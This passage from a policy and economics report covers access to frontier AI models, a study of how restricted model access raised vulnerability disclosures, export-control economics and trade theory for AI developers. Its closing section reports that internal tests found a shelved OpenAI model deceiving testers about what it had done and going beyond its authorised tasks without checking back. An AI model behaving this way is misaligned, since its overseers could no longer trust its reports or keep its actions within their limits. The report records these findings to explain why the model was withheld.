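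Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese. As a fallback, they would store the weights of an open-weight model on local servers, since a government can also close a hosting site, and rehearse the switch regularly. This is sensible for hospitals and power companies, and it costs perhaps a hundredth of what a frontier programme would. A Chinese supplier is harder to recommend to a NATO member's defence ministry, which would probably do better with two American companies and locally held weights, although a single order could cut off both companies.

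### The case for relying on allies

The argument for buying from the United States is stronger than it looked in June. Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, although Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to lobby against another cutoff. Much defensive security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the newest model, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think that a country short of money would gain more security today by patching its systems than by training models. A country that spends billions on its own data centres usually still relies on American chips.

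Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and that commercial pressure did not stop the June order. They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny access to it afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

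The comparison with Galileo supports both sides. Europe did not trust American assurances enough to do without its own satellite navigation system, but it relied on GPS for years while it built one. Galileo's satellites last for many years, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. A European equivalent for AI would need rebuilding every year at several times the cost, which makes it much harder to justify as insurance.

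Most American allies would probably do best to buy frontier access, keep a cheap fallback and negotiate the terms. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies, none of which existed in June. Allies may have to make concessions in return for such guarantees. The United Arab Emirates secured its partnership with the United States, including a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

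## What do firms with access gain, and what do restrictions cost the seller?

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, measured what customers lose by working without the better model, which a lag of four or eight months on a test does not show. His November 2026 study covered one kind of work, finding flaws in software, and compared the companies that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing with Chinese companies that Anthropic would not serve. He examined whether members found more flaws in their own products, whether they still fixed them promptly, how outside researchers responded, and whether attackers used the flaws that members published.

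### Comparing members with Chinese firms

The CVE List, an international catalogue, normally records each publicly known software flaw with the date, the affected company and often the finder. Mosk combined it with severity scores from an American government database and with 720 entries found only in China's national database. The combined data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, 12 per cent of them in Glasswing firms' products.

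The study treated the twelve launch partners as having access to Mythos Preview from April 2026 and IBM from May. The comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, which had weaker AI tools. On ExploitBench, a CAISI test of how often a model achieves its goals when attacking flawed software, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The study therefore estimates what Mythos Preview adds over other AI tools, which is what an excluded company loses.

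Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Comparing members before and after they got Mythos Preview would mix its effect with everything else that changed in spring 2026, and comparing members with other firms would mix it with the effect of Microsoft's size. Suppose a member goes from 20 disclosures a month to 60 while a Chinese firm goes from 4 to 6. The member's count triples and the Chinese firm's rises by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5). This is right only if the member would have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firm without access, which nobody can observe.

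For each firm and each month from October 2025 to September 2026, he estimated:

log(1 + disclosures) = the firm's usual level + the month's common level + β × (1 if the firm has access, otherwise 0) + chance variation

Adding 1 keeps months with no disclosures in the data, since zero has no logarithm. The estimate of β was 0.784, which means that access multiplied disclosures by e^0.784, or 2.19, an increase of about 120 per cent. Members published an average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this is about 36 more per firm each month. The margin of error is wide, from an increase of about 46 per cent to about 230 per cent.

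The members' raw average rose much more, from 29 a month to 116. Microsoft went from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month from June onward, and Google went from 70 to 671. The estimate uses a logarithm, which gives a doubling at a small firm the same weight as a doubling at a large one, so it describes a typical member better than it describes the total.

### What happened to the flaws

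Disclosures of flaws with above-median potential damage rose by about 150 per cent, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. Mythos Preview also seems to have helped find flaws other than the memory errors that AI tools find most easily. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a program crash reveals.

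The number of flaws that members' security teams found and published rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. This is the most direct evidence that the model helped, because these teams had access to it.

Mosk tested whether finding more flaws makes companies slower to fix them, using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, had reported to members and other companies. Relative to the other companies, members took no longer than before to issue fixes, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, still passed on fixes for members' flaws in a median of one day.

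Independent researchers shifted from members' code to other companies' code. Someone who had worked only on members' code in 2024 reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch than a researcher who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. For the 981 researchers who specialised in members' code, the loss was only about one flaw every two years. Part of it may not be due to the launch, since their reports on that code were already declining during 2025. Outside reports to members roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024, so members still had plenty of outside scrutiny.

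Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of members' published flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that members published each month within three months of publication. If attackers exploit 10 flaws out of 1,000 and companies then publish another 1,000 that nobody attacks, the share halves but the number of exploited flaws is still 10.

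The new flaws were therefore mostly ones that attackers were not using. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but the data do not yet show that it has. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established, because with only thirteen member firms his estimate may be less precise than he calculated. Exploited flaws are also rare, with only 59 from members and 8 from Chinese firms in one of his comparisons. Published exploit code for members' flaws rose by about two thirds, so attackers have more to work with if users are slow to install the fixes.

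### Would members have pulled ahead anyway?

Anthropic chose the members for the importance of their software rather than at random. Companies like Google might have increased their use of AI in security that spring even without Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore repeated the calculation in several ways. The percentages below are converted from his estimates in the same way as the 120 per cent above.

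| Version of the comparison | Estimated rise in members' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | About 90% |
| Members allowed a long-run trend of their own | About 99% |
| Access to Claude Opus 4.6 estimated separately | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 only | About 40% |
| A pretend launch one year earlier | About zero |

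The last row is reassuring because the method should find no effect where there was no launch. Members also showed no statistically significant divergence from the Chinese firms in the months before they got the model, though a test with only thirteen members could miss a moderate one. The increase was still at least 100 per cent when any single member was left out.

The row for Claude Opus 4.6 matters more for a customer deciding how much to worry about losing access. Anthropic released that model to the public in February 2026, but Chinese firms could not use it, so part of the members' lead may come from access to Anthropic's ordinary models. The size of that part is uncertain because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and some of its effect that month may be counted under Opus.

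The 26 non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and SAP, are the closest match to an ordinary Western company outside the programme. They could buy Anthropic's public models but had no access to Mythos Preview at the launch. The members' gain relative to these firms was only about 40 per cent. The comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 from June, but it is not publicly known whether Oracle had gained access.

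The shorter window probably explains much of the smaller figure, since members' advantage over the Chinese firms was also modest in April and May and grew after June. Still, the study provides much better evidence about a company cut off from every American model than about a company that lacks only the restricted one.

### Disclosure is not discovery

The rise in members' disclosures fits new discoveries better than a backlog of flaws they had found earlier and kept quiet about. Mosk checked how long each flaw had waited between receiving its catalogue number and being published. Disclosures that had waited less than three months rose sharply, those that had waited longer did not, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. However, a company may reserve a number only when its fix is nearly ready, so a flaw with a short wait could still be an old one.

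The disclosure count probably understates what members found. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. The estimated increase in disclosures across the thirteen members was only about 470 a month. Mosk's finding that fixes came no slower covers only published flaws, so a backlog of unpublished, unfixed flaws may be growing. He also cannot tell whether users installed the fixes.

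Chinese disclosure rules are another possible source of distortion, but the public data show little sign of it. Since September 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and they may not share details with organisations abroad other than the affected vendor. If Beijing had tightened these rules after the launch, Chinese counts would have fallen and the members' advantage would look too large. Instead, disclosures in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193. Foreign catalogues offered a way round the rules, but the share of Chinese flaws published through independent issuers barely changed, from 63 to 61 per cent. More independent researchers also received credit for finding Chinese flaws. These figures would still miss any flaws that Chinese authorities kept out of every public database.

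Many of the Chinese firms are small and publish nothing in most months, which makes their growth hard to measure, so the 90 per cent estimate, which uses only the larger named firms, is a sensible one to use. Software security is also unusually well suited to a model that finds bugs, so the results are weak evidence of what a bank or a law firm gains from frontier access.

### What suppliers lose when a market closes

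Access restrictions cost sellers revenue, as when Anthropic refused to serve Chinese-controlled firms. But the systematic evidence on how restrictions affect sellers comes from chips and other controlled goods.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers barred from exporting certain technologies to selected Chinese firms. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion. According to an earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, suppliers also dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not target, and the suppliers' profits and employment fell.

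The $130 billion is a fall in share value, not a year's lost sales, so it reflects investors' guesses about future profits and probably their fear of further controls. The falls in profits and employment are better evidence that the suppliers were worse off.

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. It examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries.

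The two results can both be true. A company can lose customers and market value while protecting its research budget, and the largest chip companies had booming demand from AI developers elsewhere to make up for lost Chinese sales. Smaller suppliers of specialised parts may not have had that demand. The 30 companies also include some outside the United States, which may have picked up business that American companies lost. Research spending can also rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the restrictions. The CSIS result is good evidence that research spending didn't collapse, but only weak evidence that the restrictions didn't reduce it modestly.

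A harsher policy would cost more. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year if they suddenly lost all their sales to China. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion between them, and companies in mainland China about $9 billion. Such a complete break has not happened.

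Long's figures also show why allies matter. If companies in friendly countries take most of the lost business, the target keeps buying similar goods and the American seller bears the cost. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed paper, accepts that controls cost companies sales and profits. It argues that their position relative to competitors matters most, so controls must also block foreign suppliers. That is a fair answer on strategy, but it makes the case for controls depend on other governments' cooperation. Another CSIS analysis, *Balancing the Ledger*, warns that a lasting loss of market share could undermine American chip companies by reducing the revenue they need to develop the next generation of chips.

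### A rival's learning and the seller's research

Controls are meant to slow a rival's learning, but they also shrink the market that funds the seller's research. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) presents a model of world trade that includes both effects.

In their model, companies pay for research out of expected profits, so a smaller market means less research. A country's technology also improves through imports, because foreign goods carry foreign knowledge. The knowledge that arrives from one trading partner depends on how much the country buys from it:

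knowledge received = constant × (partner's share of purchases)^ν × (partner's research output)

Ma and colleagues estimated ν from patent citations, which show whose ideas an inventor built on. Countries that learn quickly may also trade more, so the researchers used changes in trade that had other causes, such as better aircraft, which cut costs more on some routes than on others. Their main estimate of ν is 0.307. At that value, if China halved the share of its purchases that came from the United States, the knowledge reaching it through that trade would fall by about 19 per cent, since 0.5^0.307 is 0.81.

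The simplest version has two identical countries and no transport costs. If one of them taxes its exports by 1 per cent, technology in both countries falls by about:

(ξ ÷ 4) × (1 − α) per cent

Here ξ measures how much new knowledge extra research brings, and α is the share of spending that goes to the taxed industry. If α is 0.2 and ξ is 0.9, the value Ma and colleagues use, the fall is 0.18 per cent. The target country, which loses imports, does more research because its companies face less competition, but not enough to replace the knowledge it used to receive. The exporter loses sales and does less research. If knowledge did not travel with trade, the target's technology would improve and the control would backfire.

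They then applied the full model to American exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to China, treating controls as an export tax.

| Long-run change, per cent | 30% export tax | 100% export tax |
|---|---|---|
| American real income | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Chinese real income | −0.39 | −0.82 |
| American research, computers and electronics | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| American technology, computers and electronics | −0.1 | +0.3 |
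| Chinese research, computers and electronics | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Chinese technology, computers and electronics | −2.2 | −4.6 |

China loses far more than the United States, and tightening the controls greatly increases China's loss while hardly changing the American one. A government that cares mainly about the gap between the two countries might accept its own loss. However, a refused licence brings in no revenue, unlike a tax, so the estimate of American losses may be too low.

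In the model, Chinese research rises in chemicals, machinery and transport equipment but falls in computers and electronics, the industry that includes chips. The fall conflicts with the idea that controls spur the target to innovate. A study cited by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) offers some support for that idea. It found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". The model and the study cover different periods and controls, and neither establishes what happened to chips after 2022.

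If Washington cared only about American income, its best policy in the model would be to subsidise computer and electronics exports to China by 65 per cent, because the larger market would pay for so much research. Under the full set of best tariffs and subsidies, American income would rise by 3.95 per cent and Chinese income by 6.49 per cent. If Washington also wanted to make China poorer, it would block exports with prohibitive taxes. American income would then rise by only 1.43 per cent, about 2.5 points less, and Chinese income would fall by 1.05 per cent.

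The direction of the trade-off is more believable than its size, because these numbers depend heavily on how strongly research responds to sales. In the subsidy case, American research in computers and electronics nearly quintuples, which would take more engineers than the industry could quickly find. When Ma and colleagues held research fixed, the American gain shrank to 0.35 per cent. The case for subsidising exports in the model also weakened considerably with direct subsidies for production at home.

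### Do findings about chips apply to models?

None of the seller studies covers the sale of AI models, and some of their findings may not carry over.

A control aimed only at China would cost American model developers less than chip controls cost chip suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped selling there, and China bars companies from offering unapproved chatbots to the public. A control on all foreigners, like the June 2026 order to Anthropic, puts a much larger share of revenue at risk. Estimates based on sales to selected Chinese firms are of little use for predicting the cost of such an order.

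Model developers should also find it easier to replace a customer than the suppliers in the New York Fed paper did. The servers that answered a customer in São Paulo can answer one in Chicago the same day, so a developer that is short of computing power may lose little by refusing some foreign business. But customers can switch just as quickly to another provider or an open-weight model, while a phone maker that has designed its product around an American chip takes much longer. A restriction could therefore cost a developer little while computing power is scarce, but a great deal once foreign customers have settled elsewhere.

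The biggest difference is in how knowledge spreads. Ma and colleagues infer this from goods and patents, and their model puts all services into a single category. Customers of an AI service receive text, not the system that produces it. If training a rival system on that text is a cheap way to copy its abilities, competitors learn more from buying access than from buying chips, and restrictions protect more than the model predicts. If Chinese developers learn mainly from published papers and from people who change jobs, closing the API would make American developers lose sales and slow their rivals very little.

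## How would productivity decide which developers enter foreign markets?

A developer that can legally sell in a country must still decide whether selling there would be profitable. Economists have a standard explanation of how firms decide this, developed for manufacturers. Applied to AI, it gives definite predictions about which developers serve which countries, but some of its assumptions fit the industry poorly.

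### Why only some firms export

In *Firms in International Trade*, Bernard, Jensen and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of company records from many countries and found that exporters were larger and more productive than firms that sold only at home, and paid higher wages. Bernard and colleagues also reported that just 4 per cent of the 5.5 million firms operating in the United States in 2000 exported, and that the top tenth of those exporters accounted for 96 per cent of American exports.

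Exporters are more productive than other firms even before they start to export, so exporting cannot be the only cause of the gap. Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, explained the gap by the fixed cost of entering a foreign market. An exporter has to find buyers, study foreign rules, adapt and test its product and set up distribution. In one estimate that Melitz cites, these costs averaged more than $1 million for Colombian makers of industrial chemicals. Only the more productive firms can sell enough abroad to recover them.

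In Melitz's theory, a firm pays to set up before it knows how productive it will be. Once firms find out, the least productive close, those in the middle sell only at home, and the most productive also export. Opening a country to trade forces its weakest firms to close, because they lose customers to foreign exporters and cannot afford to export themselves. The industry's average productivity therefore rises even if no firm improves. *Firms in International Trade*, an overview from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a simulation in which a 5 per cent worldwide cut in geographic barriers raised trade by 39 per cent. The weakest plants failed, and the stronger non-exporters were the most likely to start exporting.

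Melitz cites evidence from the United States, Taiwan, Colombia, Mexico and Morocco that productive firms choose to export. *The Timing of Learning by Exporting* (2026) found the same among large and medium Ethiopian manufacturers, and also found that exporting then made firms more productive.

### The formula for a developer

Existing extensions of Melitz's theory to AI concern the firms that adopt it, which are the developers' customers. For example, *Heterogeneous Firms and AI Adoption* (Brodzicki, 2024) assumes that firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI and that non-adopters gain a little as the technology spreads. If adoption is expensive and little of the gain reaches non-adopters, a few firms come to dominate.

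The same mathematics can describe the developers themselves. In the form that Melitz and Redding (2012), in *Heterogeneous Firms and Trade*, give it, the profit from selling in one foreign market is:

profit = B × τ^(1−σ) × φ^(σ−1) − f

| Symbol | Meaning in the theory | What it stands for in API sales |
|---|---|---|
| φ | The firm's productivity | Model quality delivered per dollar of cost |
| B | Demand in the market | Local spending on AI services, adjusted down where strong rivals already sell |
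| τ | Trade cost per unit, at least 1 | The cost of delivering an answer there, relative to home, including card fees, taxes or dearer local servers |
| σ | How readily customers switch, above 1 | Roughly the percentage of sales a developer loses if it raises its price by 1 per cent |
| f | Fixed cost of entry | Legal work, customer checks, billing and language support |

B, τ and f vary by country, while φ belongs to the developer.

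The formula follows from how firms set prices. As in Athey and Scott Morton's model of imported AI, each firm charges σ ÷ (σ − 1) times its delivery cost, or 1.33 times if σ is 4. A developer twice as productive as a rival can therefore charge half as much for the same quality and, with σ at 4, earn eight times (2³) the revenue. After paying its running costs, a firm keeps 1/σ of its revenue, here a quarter, to cover f.

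Setting profit to zero gives the productivity cutoff, the lowest productivity at which entering the market pays:

φ* = τ × (f ÷ B)^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 4, the exponent is one third. If B, τ and f all start at 1, the cutoff is also 1. The table shows how different barriers change the cutoff and what three hypothetical developers would then earn.

| Change in the foreign market | Cutoff | Profit at φ = 2.0 | Profit at φ = 1.4 | Profit at φ = 1.1 |
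|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| Fixed cost doubles | 1.26 | 6.00 | 0.74 | Stays out |
| 30 per cent trade cost | 1.30 | 2.64 | 0.25 | Stays out |
| Both | 1.64 | 1.64 | Stays out | Stays out |
| Ban | None | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |

A ban leaves no cutoff, because no developer can earn revenue there, however productive it is.

Doubling the fixed cost and adding a 30 per cent trade cost have nearly the same effect on the cutoff, but the strongest developer loses a seventh of its profit when the fixed cost doubles and more than three-fifths when the trade cost applies to everything it sells. A registration requirement that costs every applicant the same is therefore a much lighter burden on a leading developer than a tax on each request.

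These figures hold B constant. In the full theory, a barrier that keeps out some developers leaves more customers for those that remain, so B rises and the cutoff goes up somewhat less than the table shows.

The productivity cutoff for exporting also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Doubling the fixed cost doubles the cutoff if σ is 2 but raises it by only 8 per cent if σ is 10, while a 30 per cent trade cost raises it by 30 per cent whatever the value of σ. The right value for AI services is uncertain. Customers can change API provider quickly, which suggests a high σ, but a company that has tested its software with one model is slower to switch.

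### What the theory predicts

More productive developers should serve more markets. Melitz notes that if entry costs differ between countries, the number of countries a firm exports to rises with its productivity. The same happens if markets differ in size. With the other values still at 1, the productivity cutoff is 0.5 in a market with B at 8 and 1.71 in one with B at 0.2. A developer with productivity of 0.8 would serve only the large market, and one with productivity of 2 would serve both.

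The countries developers serve should also be nested, meaning that a stronger developer sells everywhere a weaker one does. A single country open to the weaker developer but closed to the stronger one would contradict this prediction.

New barriers should remove the least productive developers from foreign markets first, and lower barriers should bring in the most productive of those still outside. Both predictions assume that every developer faces the same barrier. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered only its two newest models, so it removed the most capable models first.

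Protection should also keep weaker firms in business. If China's rules on public chatbots shut out American developers, some Chinese developers that would otherwise have closed can survive. This does not mean that Chinese developers are generally weak, since several compete successfully in countries where customers can choose.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

A model's answer costs almost nothing to send abroad, so the variable trade cost τ is close to 1 in most countries, and the barrier to entry is almost entirely the fixed cost of exporting. Melitz and Redding note that without this fixed cost, every firm would export.

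In Melitz's model with countries of equal size, some firms stay out of foreign markets only if τ^(σ−1) times the cost of entering one exceeds the fixed cost of operating at home. With τ near 1, entering one foreign country would have to cost more than keeping the company running, which is implausible for a frontier developer. Low productivity can therefore keep a surviving developer out only of markets that are small or unusually expensive to enter. It may not even keep developers out of small markets, since Anthropic sells in Tuvalu, so adding an ordinary country must cost it very little.

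Entry costs are also often shared across countries, although the formula treats each country separately. A developer that has complied with the EU's AI Act can sell in all 27 member states, and one that has built a system for checking customers can reuse it in other countries.

Melitz assumes that firms invest first and learn their productivity afterwards. This fits AI well, because a developer pays for a training run before it knows how good the model will be, and it cannot get the money back.

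Once a model exists, its training cost is irrelevant to whether the developer should sell it in Brazil, but the cost of training the next model affects whether anyone trains it. Suppose a run costs $2 billion and the developer expects to earn $700 million in each of three markets, or $2.1 billion in all. If one market closes, the developer will keep selling its current model in the other two, but it will not pay $2 billion for another run that would earn $1.4 billion.

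In Melitz's theory, a firm keeps the same productivity until it closes, but a leading AI model may be out of date within months. *State Dependence and Unobserved Heterogeneity in the Extensive Margin of Trade* (2020) uses a version of the theory in which firms' productivity ranks change over time. It also separates the cost of entering a market from the lower cost of staying in it.

If entering a market costs twice as much as staying in it, and developers consider only one year's profit, then with σ at 4 a newcomer needs a productivity of 1.26 and an established seller needs only 1. A developer at 1.1 would keep selling in a country it would not now enter. Melitz cites studies of Colombia, the United States and Germany that found entry costs high enough to make exporting very persistent. A short ban could therefore have lasting effects if the developer had to pay the entry cost again, though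 switching an API back on costs much less than rebuilding a network of distributors.

Foreign sales help pay for research, so a developer that loses its foreign markets could also fall further behind. Its weakness would then be partly a result of the barrier.

The theory assumes that a firm can always produce another unit at the same cost, so it enters every market where it would make a profit. A developer whose chips are fully occupied cannot produce more. If it already sells all its capacity at home, and customers in Brazil would pay the same price per token, serving them would bring in no extra revenue to cover the cost of entering Brazil.

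The chip shortage may be worst for developers with the most popular models, as Moonshot found after it launched Kimi K3. A weaker developer with idle chips might then enter a market before a stronger one. Time zones reduce the problem, because customers in Jakarta can use chips that would otherwise be idle while most Americans are asleep.

Developers compete at least as much on what their models can do as on cost. Melitz points out that making a better product at the same cost is mathematically the same as making the same product at a lower cost, so the formula can treat a more capable model as one that is cheaper to make. This works less well when a task needs a minimum level of ability. For example, a security team that needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable gains little from a cheap model that always fails to exploit it.

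*Quantifying Different Gains from Trade in Quality* (Chen, 2026) finds that, in Chinese customs records for 2013, firms that charged higher prices earned more revenue and sold to more countries. This pattern was stronger in industries that spend heavily on research. It held in pharmaceuticals, but in tobacco the higher-priced firms earned less. Frontier AI is much closer to pharmaceuticals in how it competes on quality, so the developers with the best and most expensive models should reach the most countries.

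Chen also estimated how much different countries value quality. In more than half of the industries, richer countries valued it more. If the same is true of AI, a cheap model of modest ability could sell well in poor countries where an expensive flagship has few buyers. No single ranking of developers would then predict who serves both rich and poor countries, and the nested pattern would not hold.

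Melitz and Redding acknowledge that their framework leaves out strategic behaviour between firms. It assumes that each firm is too small to affect the others and charges the same percentage above cost in every market. Only a handful of developers compete at the frontier, and they watch one another closely. OpenAI's offer of a free year of ChatGPT Go in India does not fit a constant markup, and looks more like an attempt to win customers before its competitors do. For the same reason, a developer might enter a market at a loss even if its productivity was below the cutoff.

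### When each developer has its own entry cost

In the formula, every developer faces the same fixed cost in a given market. Egger and Wang (2025), in *Estimating Export-productivity Cutoff Contours with Profit Data*, let that cost vary between firms. The single cutoff then becomes a contour, with a different productivity threshold for each level of fixed cost.

If fixed costs differ between developers, a more productive developer can stay out of a market that a less productive one enters. Suppose a developer with productivity of 1.2 faces a fixed cost of 2. Its productivity cutoff is 1.26, so it stays out. Another developer has productivity of 0.9 but faces a fixed cost of 0.5. Its cutoff is 0.79, so it enters.

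Entry costs vary widely among AI developers. Google sold advertising and cloud services in most of the world before it launched Gemini, so it already had the local staff, contracts and payment systems that a younger company has to build or rent. DeepSeek's terms leave customers to work out sanctions law themselves, so DeepSeek avoids much of the checking that Anthropic does. Safety spending might lower a developer's entry cost where governments make licences depend on it.

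Egger and Wang tested their method on 187,720 Chinese firms in 2008. They used domestic sales to represent productivity, and financing costs or fixed assets to represent the fixed costs of exporting. The threshold rose with fixed costs, as expected, but they found no clear sign that the more productive firms were the ones exporting. Above the threshold, profits rose more slowly with domestic sales, or even fell, whereas in Melitz's theory they rise faster. Exporters were particularly common among the tenth of firms with the lowest domestic sales.

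Egger and Wang suggest that interference by the government or foreign firms may explain why Chinese exporters were less productive than non-exporters. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a factory that assembles goods entirely for foreign customers has low domestic sales however efficient it is. But the exception is probably real, because other researchers they cite also found it. This matters for AI because the governments of the two leading countries take an active part in deciding who sells what abroad.

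The theory is more realistic if the fixed cost of entry can vary by developer and country, but it is also harder to test, because some set of costs would fit any pattern of entry. The productivity explanation makes a definite prediction only if someone can measure those costs separately, for example from compliance budgets or the number of staff who screen customers, and developers publish little about either.

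### Entering through another company's cloud

A developer can avoid much of the entry cost by selling through a cloud company that already operates in the country. Suppose the cloud company cuts the fixed cost from 1 to 0.25 and in return takes 30 per cent of what the developer earns before fixed costs. With B and τ at 1 and σ at 4, the developer's profit is:

- φ³ − 1 if it sells directly
- 0.7 × φ³ − 0.25 if it sells through the cloud

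Selling through the cloud lowers the productivity cutoff for entry from 1 to 0.71. Developers between 0.71 and 1.36 make the most profit this way. Those above 1.36 make more by entering directly, because the 30 per cent of their larger earnings they would give up by using the cloud exceeds the fixed cost they would save. A developer with productivity of 0.8, which could not enter directly, would make a small profit of 0.11 through the cloud.

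Minondo (2026), in *How Firms Export*, develops a fuller theory of exporting through other firms. Each company has some skill at making products and some skill at selling them abroad, and the sales operation is its "export platform". A manufacturer can use its own platform, an independent wholesaler or another manufacturer's. The two skills multiply:

joint profit before fixed costs = market attractiveness × making skill × selling skill

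The best products therefore tend to go to the best platforms. Suppose two products score 8 and 1 for making, two platforms score 4 and 1 for selling, and the market's attractiveness is 1. Putting the stronger product on the stronger platform and the weaker product on the weaker platform earns 33 in total (8 × 4 + 1 × 1), while swapping them earns 12 (8 × 1 + 1 × 4).

In Minondo's theory, a company can export directly, export through another firm, act only as an intermediary, or sell its own products alongside other firms'. Google is in the last group, since its cloud service offers both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A company that uses its own platform saves the cost of negotiating with another firm, so a cloud company may favour its own model over a slightly better competitor's.

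New requirements for resellers, such as checking every customer's ownership, would make contracts between developers and cloud companies more expensive. The number of products that reach customers through another firm's platform would then fall or stay the same. Developers with strong sales operations of their own would be least affected, while some of the others would have to leave the market.

Cloud companies don't fully match the platforms in Minondo's theory. The theory assigns each product to a single platform, but Anthropic sells Claude through several. It also covers only one foreign country, while much of a cloud company's value to a developer is that one contract opens many countries. Minondo assumes that each further product costs a platform at least as much to handle as the one before, which is plausible for AI models because each needs testing, support and a share of scarce chips.

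Cloud sales also change which developers a new barrier excludes. If several developers sell in Indonesia through the same American cloud, a restriction on that cloud would close that channel to all of them, and those without their own sales operation would lose the market however good their models are.

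## How would safety investment decide which developers enter foreign markets?

A developer productive enough to profit in a foreign country may still fail to sell there because the government refuses permission or customers do not trust its model. Safety investment, such as testing and compliance work, might solve both problems. It might also keep a model off the market if the developer's own tests find something worrying.

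### How safety spending can open a market

Some governments already make access depend on safety work. China's internet regulator reviews a chatbot's safety assessment before launch, and the European Commission can withdraw a model from the market if its developer fails to meet its obligations under the AI Act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic's two newest models after the company trained a new classifier.

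Regulators need some way to judge developers' safety work. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest using safety cases, as the nuclear and aviation industries already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides whether to allow the system.

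In one sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. The developer might argue, using test results and reports from outside red teams, that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. The argument expires once the model improves beyond a stated margin, and the developer must then repeat some of the work. It also holds only for a stated setting, including who can use the model. A safety case for Anthropic's Fable 5 would not cover Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

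There is little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but found few empirical studies, and critics in other industries say that safety cases create false confidence. Nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a much more dangerous model is safe. A government that licensed models on the basis of safety cases might end up favouring the developers that write the most persuasive documents.

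Customers may also pay for safety when no law requires it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

Safety work done for one country can also make it cheaper to enter another. A developer can reuse its test records and security controls wherever regulators accept them. Work done to comply with the EU AI Act helps much less in China, where the tests cover political content that European regulators do not ask about.

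### When a developer withholds its own model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

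Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

OpenAI had already slowed the release of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

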